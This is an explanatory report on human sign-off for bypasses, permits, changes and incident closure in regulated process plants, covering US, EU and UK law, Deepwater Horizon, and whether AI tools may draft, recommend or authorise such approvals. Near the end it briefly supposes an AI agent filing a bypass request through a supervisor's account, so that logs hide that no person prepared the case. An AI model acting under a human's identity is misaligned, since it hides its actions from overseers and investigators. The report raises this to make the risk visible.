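# Human sign-off on safety-critical approvals in regulated process industries

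## Plant approvals and the terms used for them

A process plant turns raw materials into products by moving them through pipes, vessels and tanks, where they mix, react, boil or separate. Refineries, chemical works and many drug factories are process plants. Because they hold large quantities of flammable, toxic or pressurised material in one place, certain decisions require an authorised person's agreement. A sign-off is a recorded decision by that person that lets a hazardous action go ahead or closes a safety question. The approver is the person who gives the sign-off and is accountable for it.

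Most sign-offs are for routine jobs, such as welding a bracket or swapping a pump, and the paperwork is in order. Dangerous requests can be hard to tell apart from these because they often arrive on the same form, during the same busy shift.

### Layers of protection

A hypothetical tank stores a flammable solvent. A pump fills it, and the control system stops the pump based on the reading from a level gauge. If the level keeps rising, the gauge's reading sets off an alarm in the control room, and an operator has some time to stop the transfer by hand. A separate level switch, with its own wiring, sits above the alarm point. When solvent reaches the switch, the inlet valve closes, regardless of the gauge's reading or whether anyone has noticed. This is a safety interlock, an automatic function that stops equipment or blocks an action when a measured condition becomes dangerous; plant staff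 often call it a trip. The sensors, logic and valves that carry out such interlocks make up the safety instrumented system (SIS), which engineers keep separate from normal process control so that one fault does not disable both. If all of these measures fail, a wall around the tank holds the spill.

Serious accidents are rare because solvent reaches the ground only when several of these protections fail together. They are severe for much the same reason, because by then whatever would have kept the event small has already failed and a large stock of material is available to burn. There can also be fewer independent layers than there appear to be. The tank's alarm depends on the gauge, so if the gauge sticks at a low reading, the control system and the alarm both fail, the operator has no reason to act, and only the trip can stop the pump before solvent spills.

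US guidance groups safeguards a little differently. *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management (Nonmandatory)*, non-binding advice from OSHA, the federal workplace-safety regulator, describes the primary lines of defence as running the process as designed, with the chemicals contained, and sending any excess somewhere safe, such as a flare or an overflow tank. Sprinklers, drainage and dikes (walls like the one around the tank) are secondary because they act after a release. Emergency plans come third. The gauge, alarm and trip all belong to the primary defence, and maintenance and modification disturb these parts most directly.

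Accidents are rare, so a clean accident record is weak evidence that a plant's approvers were checking anything. A supervisor can approve badly for years without a release if another layer of protection holds each time. Yet 82% of organisations still relied always or often on after-the-fact indicators such as incidents, violations and claims, according to Cority's *State of EHS+ Technology* (2026), a software vendor's survey of 2,000 senior leaders in environment, health and safety (EHS) and sustainability.

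### Four decisions that wait for a person

A bypass temporarily disables a safety interlock, usually for testing, repair or start-up. The approver decides whether the plant may keep running without that protection, for how long, and with what compensating measure (a temporary substitute for the missing protection). Typically the person in charge of the running unit decides, with advice from an instrument or process-safety engineer, before anyone disables the interlock. If the repair overruns, the approver must decide again. OSHA counts changes to alarms and interlocks among the changes that need formal review, and warns that temporary changes "have caused a number of catastrophes over the years". It advises setting a time limit and monitoring it, since temporary changes otherwise tend to become permanent.

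A permit to work authorises a specified hazardous job at a stated place and time under stated precautions. Someone from operations usually issues it, shortly before the job starts, to the person who will do or lead the work. The approver has to know what else is going on nearby. OSHA asks that the permit procedure tie in with the rules for locking out energy sources, opening pipework, entering confined spaces and doing hot work such as welding. It also asks that the hazards be communicated both to the workers and to the operators whose actions could endanger them. Operations makes a second decision when the job is complete and it takes the equipment back. If nobody closes the permit, the control room may not know whether a pipe is open.

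Management of change (MOC) is the procedure by which people review and approve a change to plant, materials, procedures or staffing before they make it. Much of the difficulty is in recognising that something is a change. OSHA exempts only "replacement in kind", and its example of a change is a maintenance department replacing a steel valve with a brass one. Revisions to computer programs also count. One authorised person with a checklist may be enough for a minor, well-understood change, but for a complex one OSHA suggests a hazard evaluation and approvals from operations, maintenance and safety. After the work is done, and before hazardous material enters the plant, people carry out a pre-startup safety review to check that the plant was built and prepared as approved.

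Root-cause closure is the decision that an incident's causes are established and its corrective actions are sufficient and complete. Incidents include near misses, which OSHA expects employers to investigate if they could reasonably have ended in a catastrophic release. OSHA's guidance describes the investigating team in detail (several disciplines, trained in interviewing, with people from the area where the incident happened) but does not specify who should accept the team's findings. In practice, a unit or site manager often does so weeks or months later, long after the plant has restarted. This approval does not start any dangerous activity, but it ends the search for causes, so if the team identified the wrong cause, the actual cause remains.

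### The tank's bad year

During a periodic test, a technician simulates a high level in the solvent tank and the inlet valve does not move, so the trip has failed. The site still needs solvent, and the technician cannot work on the circuit without disturbing the valve, so operations asks for a bypass while transfers continue. The obvious compensating measure is to have an operator watch the level. The approver should ask what the operator will be watching, because if it is the gauge, a gauge fault could mislead the operator and also stop the alarm from working.

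The repair needs a permit. The switch sits on the tank roof, where there may be solvent vapour, and the technician has to open its housing with tools that could make a spark. Operations staff must also be sure that nobody will start a transfer during the repair.

The old level switch works again, but its manufacturer has stopped making it, and the site soon fits a different model. The new switch bolts onto the same flange and does the same job, so the storekeeper calls it like for like, but it may sense the level by another principle or behave differently when it loses power. Before any change form exists, someone has to judge whether the new switch is a replacement in kind or a change.

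Some months later, a transfer continues past the alarm, and the new trip does not close the valve. An operator on patrol sees the level near the rim and shuts the valve by hand before anything spills. An investigation begins, and the easiest explanation is that the control room missed an alarm. A manager has to decide whether to accept it.

### What one signature can hide

The signature on the bypass form can stand for up to four acts. Someone prepared the case by finding out which interlock was involved, what it protects against, how long the repair would take and what could stand in for it. Someone may have checked that case against something other than the form, such as the wiring drawing or the tank. Someone authorised the action, which gave a technician the right to disable the trip. And someone will answer for the result to the company, a regulator or a court.

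On a night shift, one supervisor may prepare, check and authorise a job in ten minutes. On a large modification, an engineer prepares the work, several departments check it, and a manager who has never seen it authorises it. Both arrangements can be sound. But a signature looks the same whether the checking took an hour or did not happen, and on a form with five signatures, each signer can assume that one of the others did the checking.

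Preparing a bypass request is different from checking it. Suppose an AI tool drafts the request for the solvent tank and describes the high-level alarm as having its own sensor, which is true of the neighbouring tank but not of this one. A supervisor who knows the tank, or who opens the wiring drawing, would catch the error. Someone with less experience would have a convincing request that counts one protection too many. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output despite evidence against it or to miss what it omits, would make them more likely to sign.

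Separating the acts also makes it easier to specify what software is meant to do. If a tool prepares a case, the case still has to be checked, and a tool that does the checking may be useful even if nobody would let it authorise. Answering for the result differs from the other acts because it depends on law and employment as much as on competence, and the legal duties vary between approvals.

### The tools on offer

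An AI tool is software whose output comes from a trained model. Many of the newer ones use a large language model (LLM), a model trained on text that produces text, and that a plant can connect to its documents, software and data. The plainest use is drafting: the tool turns a technician's notes into a bypass request or an incident description. Search tools answer questions from procedures, drawings and old reports. Conflict detection compares records that people tend to read separately, such as two permits for the same pipe, or a change request and an overdue inspection. For diagnosis, VelocityEHS (2026) lists a root-cause identifier and a corrective-action advisor among its products, and 

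*AI advances take safety to new heights* describes alarm guidance, announced by Chevron and Honeywell in October 2024, that would give operators specific actions to take. Agents go further because they carry out several steps on their own. In *5 AI Trends Defining the Future of Process Safety*, Shah (2026) describes agents that link reports, inspections and change requests to reveal patterns people might miss. With enough access, an agent could also file a bypass request, route it and, in principle, approve it.

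### Who uses them, and who paid to find out

Several surveys from 2026 measure AI adoption in workplace safety, and companies that sell safety software or training paid for most of them. The exception is the survey by the American Society of Safety Professionals (ASSP), a professional body. Its results appear in Occupational Health & Safety's *ASSP Survey Finds AI Adoption Growing in Workplace Safety* (2026) and, more briefly, in NewsBreak's *Safety Leaders Build A.I. Programs Slowly as Ethics and Data Gaps Persist*. Wolters Kluwer, a software vendor, and the National Safety Council, a safety organisation, jointly commissioned *The Safety Shift* (2026). Evotix, which also sells safety software, ran its survey with the What Works Institute. FMJ's *Safety professionals warn of AI over-reliance risk as adoption accelerates* summarises a UK survey by Astutis, a training provider.

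| Survey | Respondents | Reported use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| ASSP, in Occupational Health & Safety and NewsBreak | Nearly 1,000 safety professionals | 86% exploring or scaling; 58% still in discovery; 5% fully integrated |
| Wolters Kluwer and the National Safety Council | 1,053 US safety leaders | 20% extensive; 62% moderate or limited; 16% piloting; 2% none |
| Cority | 2,000 senior leaders worldwide | 5% embedded across workflows; 95% report use outside approved systems |
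| Evotix | 135 safety leaders in North America and Europe | 59% use AI outputs for safety decisions |
| Astutis, in FMJ | Health and safety professionals | One in ten actively use AI |

The figures conflict less than they seem to, because they count different things. EHS Today's *AI Adoption Accelerating in Workplace Safety* (2026) explains that the ASSP counts an organisation as "exploring" AI if it is researching the technology or running a pilot. The 86% therefore includes companies that have not yet used an AI tool in any safety decision. A low figure can also serve a vendor's interest. Cority's 5% supports the case for buying an integrated platform, which Cority sells.

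Evidence specific to process plants is thin. Wolters Kluwer's *Evaluating AI adoption for EHS across US industries* (2026) puts energy and chemicals, and oil and gas, among the leading sectors. Datacor (2026), a vendor to the process industries, released a survey of more than 274 smaller companies in which 60% of the chemical firms that had completed a proof of concept gained value within a quarter. That figure excludes firms that never completed a proof of concept, and it measures business value, not safety.

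None of these figures separately measures the use of AI in bypasses, permits, changes or root-cause closure. The closest finding is about digital records. Only 30% of respondents to a survey by Wolters Kluwer and the National Safety Council had digitalised their permit-to-work systems, the lowest share of the eleven processes listed, compared with 50% for incident reporting and investigation. Where permits are still on paper, a tool for detecting clashes between them has little data to use.

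Evotix's survey comes closest to the approver's position. Among respondents whose organisations use AI outputs for safety decisions, 97% said that a person reviews the output before anyone acts on it, but only 44% said that reviewers have explicit authority to disagree with the AI and document the disagreement. Only about 80 people are in this group, so the exact share deserves little weight. The difference between review and authority to disagree still matters, because a supervisor at the solvent tank who may read the tool's recommendation but has no clear right to refuse it is at most checking it, even if the form records an approval.

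## Finding which approvals the law reserves to people

An employer can usually choose who approves a bypass, a permit or a change, and how much authority that person has. For a few decisions, however, the law reserves the approval to someone in a stated role. These exceptions are rarely obvious in regulations for hazardous plants, because most of the requirements begin with "the employer shall" and name no job title.

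### How to read a rule for its approver

The first step is to check whether the rule applies. The main US rule for process plants is 29 CFR (Code of Federal Regulations) 1910.119, which dates from OSHA's *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992). The current text, eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, covers processes that hold at least a set quantity of a listed chemical, such as 1,500 pounds of chlorine, or at least 10,000 pounds of flammable gas or liquid. It excludes flammable liquids in atmospheric-pressure tanks if they stay below their boiling point without refrigeration, so it probably doesn't cover the solvent tank with the failed trip. A site may still apply the same procedures to the tank as company policy, and OSHA's other rules protect anyone who works on it.

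The next step is to check who has to act. "The employer shall" puts the duty on the company, which can act through anyone it chooses, while "the entry supervisor shall sign" assigns the signature to a specific role. The verb also matters, because authorising, approving or signing something means making a decision, whereas an employer can "address" or "document" something without anyone in particular deciding that it is acceptable. The last step is to check the definitions and cross-references, which are easy to skip but sometimes name a person whom the main text leaves out.

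Some rules require the approver to hold a particular role or qualification. Others require authorisation but let the employer choose who gives it. Still others require only that the company has a working system for managing its hazards.

### Approvals tied to a role

The inside of a tank is a confined space because a person can get in to work, but the ways in and out are limited and nobody is meant to stay there. If such a space contains a serious hazard, 29 CFR 1910.146 forbids entry until the entry supervisor has signed the permit. The employer must choose an entry supervisor, who may be a foreman or crew chief. The supervisor must know the hazards, including the symptoms of exposure, check that the permit records every required test, confirm that rescuers are available, and end the entry if conditions become unacceptable.

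Nuclear power is outside the process industries but has one of the clearest examples. Under 10 CFR 50.54(x), a reactor's operating company may depart from its licence in an emergency if the action is needed immediately to protect the public and no permitted action is apparent that would protect people equally well. Paragraph (y) requires that at least a licensed senior operator approve the action beforehand (or a certified fuel handler, if the reactor has permanently shut down). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses senior operators individually, after a medical examination, a written examination and an operating test. A plant manager without the licence cannot give this approval alone.

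The nuclear rule gives much better assurance that approvers are competent because the regulator examines them, whereas under 1910.146 the employer judges whether its own foreman knows enough.

### What OSHA's process safety standard requires

Most of 1910.119 lets the employer choose the approver, but several paragraphs specify who must do the work before approval.

**Hazard analysis.** A team must carry out the analysis using HAZOP (a hazard and operability study, which examines a design section by section for deviations, their causes and their consequences) or another accepted method. The team must have expertise in engineering and operations and include "at least one employee who has experience and knowledge specific to the process". One member must also know the method. A team that meets the same conditions must update the analysis at least every five years. The employer must have a system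 for resolving the team's recommendations and documenting the result. The standard does not specify who may reject a recommendation, so a manager who took no part in the analysis can do it.

**Pre-startup safety review.** The employer must perform the review for new facilities, and for modified ones if the modification changes the recorded process safety information. Before hazardous chemicals enter the process, the review must confirm that the construction matches the design, that adequate procedures are in place, that operators have completed their training, and that the hazard analysis (for a new facility) or change procedure (for a modified one) is complete. The word "confirm" suggests a judgement, but the regulation's paragraph on the review doesn't specify a role or qualification, or require a signature.

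**Hot work.** The employer "shall issue a hot work permit" for welding, cutting and other spark-producing work on or near a covered process. The permit must give the authorised dates and the object of the work, and document that the fire precautions in 29 CFR 1910.252(a) are in place. The permit requirement alone does not specify who or what must issue the permit, but 1910.252(a) requires management to designate an individual to authorise cutting and welding outside areas designed for it, and that individual must inspect the area before work starts. The cross-reference therefore reserves this authorisation to a person who has inspected the area.

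The employer must "establish and implement" written procedures for managing change, except for a replacement in kind, which the standard defines as one that "satisfies the design specification". The procedures must assure that five matters are addressed before any change: the technical basis, the effect on safety and health, changes to operating procedures, the time the change needs, and "authorization requirements for the proposed change". The standard contains nothing else on who approves a change, so an employer may require one signature for a new gasket material and six for a new reactor.

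The federal standard lets an employer choose who approves a change, but it also requires the employer to "implement" its procedure, so that choice has legal force until the employer revises it. If a company's procedure requires the operations manager to approve every change to an interlock, and a shift supervisor approves one instead, the company has failed to implement its procedure and may have breached the standard.

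**Failed interlocks.** The standard lets an employer keep using deficient equipment until a safe and prompt repair only if "necessary means are taken to assure safe operation". The standard never uses the word "bypass", but this condition is the legal basis for compensating measures. It does not specify who must judge whether those measures are enough. Companies look for the detail in engineering standards, chiefly IEC 61511 for safety instrumented systems.

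**Incident investigation.** The employer must start an investigation within 48 hours. The team must include "at least one person knowledgeable in the process involved", and a contract employee if the incident involved a contractor's work. Its report must set out the contributing factors and any recommendations. The employer must resolve these, document the corrective actions and review the report with affected staff. This paragraph of the regulation does not require anyone to approve the causes. Companies have added root-cause closure as a decision with an approver.

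OSHA generally lets employers decide who may authorize the start of a hazardous action, but it requires operating procedures to assign responsibility for emergency shutdown "to qualified operators".

### EPA's rule is under revision

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates many of the same plants through its Risk Management Program, which aims to protect the surrounding public as well as workers. The requirements for Program 3, the tier with the most extensive prevention duties, closely follow OSHA's. For example, eCFR's *Incident investigation* has the same 48-hour limit and condition on team membership. EPA's rule on change, 40 CFR 68.75, also requires procedures to cover authorisation but does not specify who must give it.

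EPA has reversed its position on additional duties several times. According to EPA's *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026), it adopted new duties in 2017, most of which never took effect, withdrew or modified a number of them in 2019, and restored many in 2024. The main 2024 additions have a compliance date of 10 May 2027, according to the provision-by-provision account in Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), published on 24 February 2026, proposes to remove or narrow much of the 2024 rule. The agency extended the comment deadline from 10 April to 11 May, according to SBA Office of Advocacy's *EPA Extends Comment Period for Proposed Risk Management Program Updates* (2026).

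The proposal had not become law by 7 August 2026, when the law firm Spencer Fane published *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026). The firm counted about 31,000 comments on the proposal, expected a final rule in late 2026, and advised plants to keep complying with the existing rules until then.

Several of the proposed changes would affect approvals. EPA would remove the 2024 stop-work requirements, under which companies must let knowledgeable employees refuse a task that could cause a catastrophic release. It would also stop requiring companies to record why they declined a recommendation from a hazard analysis. OSHA's standard would still require them to document how they resolved the recommendation, but a much less detailed record could satisfy it, making it harder for a later investigator to tell whether the approver had a reason. The proposal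 also covers how long plants must keep hot work permits, which is three years under EPA's 2024 rule but only until the job is complete under OSHA's standard.

EPA is least decided about third-party audits. The 2024 rule requires an outside auditor after one reportable accident. EPA now offers two alternatives: drop the requirement, or apply it only to facilities with two accidents in five years and let it expire after ten years. EPA argues that it lacks evidence of benefit and that most facilities do not have a second accident. Of the 801 facilities with a reportable accident between 2004 and 2013, 522 had no other within ten years. The remaining 279 (35%) had at least one more, which is a large share if the purpose is to find plants whose own checks have failed. EPA still believes that some facilities do not audit themselves adequately.

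Holland & Knight's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback Of Chemical Safety Requirements* reports that EPA also bases its case on a fall in reportable accidents from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023. Because the fall came before the 2024 requirements, it suggests that conditions were improving without them, but it cannot show whether they would have prevented some of the 81 accidents in 2023.

EPA's 2024 root-cause requirement does not call for a named person to accept the result of an incident investigation. It applies to accidents serious enough to enter a facility's reported accident history. The company must determine root causes "using a recognized method" and complete its report within 12 months, unless the agency in charge extends the limit. J. J. Keller's *Incident investigation* reprints the wording for Program 3, and eCFR has the equivalent for Program 2, a less demanding tier. EPA's proposal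 describes root-cause analysis as something the agency "already requires", although companies have until May 2027 to comply. The requirement looks likely to remain, because incident investigation is not on EPA's list of provisions to change.

### Europe, and standards that companies adopt

European law specifies even less about individual approvals. The Seveso III Directive (2012/18/EU), the EU's law on major chemical accidents, requires operators to take all necessary measures to prevent them and to have a written prevention policy. The safety management system that implements this policy must cover roles and responsibilities, training, safe operation, planned modifications and learning from accidents. The UK's Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH) impose much the same duties. Operators of sites with the largest inventories must also send the authorities a safety report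 showing that the system works.

Neither law requires a particular person to sign a change or a permit, but both are at least as strict as OSHA's standard. A UK operator has more freedom in how it arranges approvals, but it has to prove more afterwards. A US employer can point to a completed procedure, while a UK operator has to show that it took "all measures necessary", and an approval by someone who did not understand the plant would be poor evidence of that.

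ISO 45001, the international standard for occupational health and safety management, requires an organisation to assign responsibilities and authorities, make sure workers are competent, and control planned changes. Top management, which the standard defines as a person or group of people, remains accountable after it delegates. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, gives more operational detail in *Guidelines for Risk Based Process Safety* (2007). The book sets out twenty elements, including some, such as process safety competency and the conduct of operations, that have no direct counterpart in 1910.119. It advises companies to match the depth of a review to the risk, and extends readiness checks to restarts after a shutdown, even if nobody has modified the plant.

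Neither document is law, but each binds a company that has adopted it or accepted it in a contract, for example with a customer or insurer. OSHA refers readers to CCPS for hazard analysis methods, but only in its non-binding guidance. However, a US company that copies a CCPS approval scheme into its change procedure is legally required to implement it.

The table shows the results for the main decisions. In the last column, "yes" means the wording makes little sense unless a human gives the approval.

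| Decision | Rule | Who must approve | Does the wording presuppose a natural person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering a hazardous confined space | 29 CFR 1910.146 | Entry supervisor, by signature | Yes |
| Departing from a nuclear licence in an emergency | 10 CFR 50.54(x) and (y) | Licensed senior operator, as a minimum | Yes |
| Hot work near a covered process | 29 CFR 1910.119(k), with 1910.252(a) | Employer issues the permit; a designated individual inspects and authorises | Not in 1910.119(k); yes in 1910.252(a) |
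| Accepting a hazard analysis | 29 CFR 1910.119(e) | Not specified | Yes for the team; silent on acceptance |
| Running with a failed interlock | 29 CFR 1910.119(j) and (l) | Whoever the employer's procedure specifies | No |
| Changing the plant | 29 CFR 1910.119(l); 40 CFR 68.75 | Whoever the employer's procedure specifies | No |
| Starting up after a change | 29 CFR 1910.119(i) | Employer | No |
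| Closing an incident investigation | 29 CFR 1910.119(m); 40 CFR 68.81 | Not specified | Yes for the team; silent on closure |
| Changing a major-hazard site in the EU or UK | Seveso III; COMAH | Whoever the operator's management system specifies | No |

### Could software be the authoriser?

Suppose the site with the solvent tank adds a line to its change procedure allowing software to authorise a new level switch if its model is on an approved list, the hazard analysis is current and every other protection on the tank is in service. Suppose also that the tank is part of a covered process, so 1910.119(l) applies.

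On a literal reading, the procedure could comply with paragraph (l). The employer has written it down, it includes authorisation requirements, and the paragraph does not require the authoriser to sign or to hold a particular job title or qualification. The same reading applies to the pre-startup review and EPA's equivalent rules. Seveso III and COMAH do not rule it out either, provided the operator can show that the arrangement controls the hazard.

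The law reserves approvals tied to a role to people, though the exact word matters. US federal law normally counts companies as "persons", so "person" alone does not guarantee a human being. "Individual" is much stronger evidence that a human is required. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a federal appeals court held that an AI system could not be an inventor because the Patent Act defines an inventor as an individual. The hot work rule uses "individual". The confined-space rule uses "person", but its examples (employer, foreman, crew chief) and the duties it lists make clear that it means a human. Software can fill in the entry permit, but the entry supervisor still has to sign it.

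The employer must assure that somebody has considered the effect of a change on safety, and it cannot pass that duty to a program. A lawyer arguing against software in the remaining cases would probably start with this duty. But the duty makes the company just as liable when a careless engineer signs as when a program does, and it doesn't determine who may authorise the change.

The competence requirements are a better argument for reserving approval to people. The standard requires people with knowledge of the process for hazard analysis, incident investigation and compliance audits, and OSHA describes hazard analysis as "dependent on good judgement", with a team leader who should be impartial. It would be odd to require experienced people for the analysis but no human judgement when the company acts on it. When OSHA wrote the standard in 1992, it also had little reason to exclude software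 that could review a change, so the lack of an explicit ban is weak evidence that the standard permits it. But the competence requirements apply to the teams, and OSHA did not extend them to the person who authorises a change. The remark about judgement also comes from non-binding guidance.

The US Occupational Safety and Health Act makes it a crime for an employer to cause an employee's death by a wilful violation, with up to six months in prison for a first offence. The Clean Air Act, on which EPA's rule rests, punishes knowing violations, including those by responsible corporate officers. In the UK, the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employees to take reasonable care, and makes directors and managers liable if the company's offence happened with their consent or through their neglect. If a program gave the approval, a court could not usefully ask what it knew or neglected,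 and would have to examine the people who chose the software, set its limits or ignored its errors.

None of these arguments amounts to a prohibition, and the question appears to be untested in court. The more defensible reading is that, where the employer chooses the approver, the text allows software to authorise narrow, well-defined changes. The employer would have to show that competent people set the conditions and that the five matters in paragraph (l) were addressed for each change. Using a general-purpose model to read a change request and decide whether it seems safe would be much harder to defend. Rules written for AI can further restrict what software may approve, and drug-manufacturing law reserves certain approvals to a quality unit.

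### Who answered for Deepwater Horizon

The argument from penalties works only if people who give bad approvals are held to account. The prosecutions after the Deepwater Horizon accident give reason to doubt that they will be. On 20 April 2010, gas from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the drilling rig and killed eleven people. (OSHA's process safety standard did not apply, because it excludes well drilling.) Earlier that day, the crew had lowered the pressure in the well to test whether it was sealed. The readings were abnormal, but BP's two well site leaders, Robert Kaluza and Donald Vidrine, accepted the test as a success, which was in effect a sign-off. The crew then replaced heavy drilling mud with lighter seawater.

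In 2012, federal prosecutors charged Vidrine and Kaluza each with 22 counts of manslaughter and one pollution misdemeanour. Eleven of the manslaughter counts relied on a statute about deaths caused by ships' officers and others employed on vessels. A judge dismissed those counts, and an appeals court agreed in 2015 that the statute covered people who run the vessel, not those in charge of the well. Prosecutors dropped the other manslaughter counts later that year. Vidrine pleaded guilty to the misdemeanour and received ten months' probation. A jury acquitted Kaluza of the same charge in 2016.

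Prosecutors also charged three people over their conduct after the explosion. A BP engineer who deleted messages and a Halliburton manager who deleted computer simulations pleaded guilty to misdemeanours and received probation. A jury acquitted a BP executive of making false statements about the size of the leak. Nobody went to prison. BP itself pleaded guilty to eleven felony counts under the statute that did not cover its well site leaders, along with other charges, and agreed to pay $4 billion.

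These outcomes depended partly on the wording of one maritime law, and prosecutors might do better under another statute. But the company's guilt did not depend on convicting either of the men who accepted the test. An employer that lets software authorise a change should expect the same legal exposure, and one that keeps a human signature mainly to have someone to blame may still be blamed itself.

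## Checking what the rules on AI allow

Rules on AI can limit an employer's freedom to choose who or what gives an approval. The limits depend on the country, the industry and whether the AI tool drafts, recommends or makes the decision.

### Whether a tool is high-risk in the EU

A plant in the EU should begin with the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), which is binding and applies across industries. Most of its duties concern "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) describe two ways a system can fall into this category. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

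One route is Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. Its entry on critical infrastructure covers safety components in six areas, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard: critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Oil refining and chemical production are not among them.

The EU AI Act's high-risk rules apply to chemical plants mainly through product-safety law, the subject of the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026). Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the EU laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product. For process plants, the important laws are those on machinery, pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres. The Seveso III Directive is not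 in Annex I because it regulates sites, not products.

Both routes depend on the term "safety component", which the European Union redefined in July 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, defines a safety component as any component that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. A component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce such risks, and the supplier determines that purpose. Tools that serve only the non-safety aspects of user assistance, efficiency, automation or quality control do not count unless their failure would endanger health and safety, so a supplier cannot avoid the category just by calling its product an assistant.

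Suppose a gas company, whose network Annex III covers, uses an AI tool for bypass requests. If the tool only drafts the request, it is probably not a safety component, because a person still has to find out whether the bypass is safe. If the tool's approval releases the bypass, it is very likely a safety component, because a wrong answer directly removes a protection and could endanger people. A tool that recommends approval or refusal is harder to place. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Commission's draft guidelines limit Annex III's infrastructure entry to systems that directly protect physical integrity, and exclude those that only provide information. That would help a supplier argue that a recommending tool is not high-risk. But the firm also reports that the Act's exemption for preparatory tasks does not cover a system that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation.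 Until the question is settled, the gas company would be wise to treat a recommending tool as high-risk.

The same tool at a chemical works is probably outside the category, however much authority the site gives it, because chemical production is not in Annex III and the tool is not part of a product that Annex I covers. The Act can therefore be stricter about bypasses on a town's gas supply than at a chlorine plant.

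| AI tool | Route | High-risk? | Duties start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts or recommends bypass decisions at a chemical works | None | Probably not | Not applicable |
| Shuts off a town's gas supply at dangerous pressure | Annex III, critical infrastructure | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Limits the pressure in a reactor, as part of a safety device | Annex I, pressure equipment | Yes, if the law requires outside assessment | 2 August 2028 |
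| Stops a packaging machine when a hand enters it | Annex I, machinery | Yes, on the same condition, but machinery law will set the duties | 2 August 2028 |
| Scores supervisors on how carefully they check permits | Annex III, employment | Yes | 2 December 2027 |

Annex III also covers systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance. A company that uses AI to find supervisors who approve too quickly is therefore probably using a high-risk system, even if its bypass tool is not one.

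The Omnibus moved machinery to a part of Annex I where very little of the AI Act applies directly. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that manufacturers will then, in principle, not need separate assessments for the AI component and the whole machine. Pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres stay under the AI Act, but the Commission has until August 2027 to specify where product law already protects people equally well. In those cases, it may relax the Act's requirements, including the one on human oversight.

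### What Article 14 asks of a human overseer

Article 14 requires the supplier to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The supplier must also help overseers stay aware that they may rely on the system too much, which the article calls automation bias.

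The company that uses the system has a matching duty under Article 26 to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The organisations in Evotix's survey that gave their reviewers no explicit authority to disagree with the AI would struggle to meet this duty.

Neither article requires a person to approve each output of a safety component. The Act does require human confirmation for remote biometric identification, where at least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers therefore could have required confirmation for safety components too, and chose not to. An AI system may close a valve without prior approval as long as somebody can step in, which is sensible if the valve has to close within a second. But a bypass request can usually wait ten minutes for a supervisor, and for decisions like that Article 14 provides less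 protection than an ordinary sign-off.

A company can also take on the supplier's duties without meaning to. If a water utility buys access to a general-purpose LLM and uses it to decide which interlocks may be bypassed, the utility has given the model a high-risk purpose and becomes its provider under Article 25. It must then meet the design requirements. The original supplier must normally help with documents and technical access, but under the Omnibus this duty does not apply if the supplier has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The supplier's terms are therefore worth checking before such a project starts.

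The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026 for Annex III and August 2027 for Annex I. The European Union postponed them to the dates in the table because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A supplier that lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date can generally keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A plant could therefore buy an AI safety device in 2029 that was not designed to meet Article 14. A plant that wants an override and a safe stop should require them in the contract.

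Every employer that uses AI, whatever the risk, must already take measures to support its staff's AI literacy. The Omnibus softened this duty too, so employers no longer have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

### Guidance for plant control systems

The most direct official statement on AI and plant safety is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published this voluntary guidance jointly with the FBI, the US National Security Agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, and cybersecurity agencies in Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK.

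The agencies write that "AI such as LLMs almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can hallucinate, producing plausible but false information. By "safety" they mean functional safety, the prevention of physical harm from the equipment under control, so a decision to bypass an interlock fits the description well. The advice is one entry in a table of risks. The agencies offer no test results to support it and do not define a safety decision. A plant that wanted to go against the advice would need good evidence of its own.

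The advice allows AI to draft and recommend. For passive systems, the agencies suggest feeding the AI's recommendations into the plant's existing change management process, where an approver would decide on them. Active systems influence the equipment directly, and a problem can escalate before operators notice it, so the agencies advise limiting AI control without a human in the loop. If AI updates the control logic, the plant should set safety thresholds or use independent sensors that bring a person in. It should also decide in advance how poor the AI's performance can get before operators switch back to conventional controls.

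"Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety," the agencies write, without assigning the responsibility to any particular role or changing who is liable.

CISA and its partners advise that logs identify the AI separately from any human user. Otherwise, if an agent files a bypass request through a supervisor's account, the record will show that the supervisor filed it, and an investigator may never learn that no person prepared the case. The agencies also want operators to know how often the system raises false alarms and misses real faults, and how the number of false alarms compares with the number of real faults. If faults are rare, most of a tool's warnings can be wrong even when it is right about healthy equipment 95% of the time.

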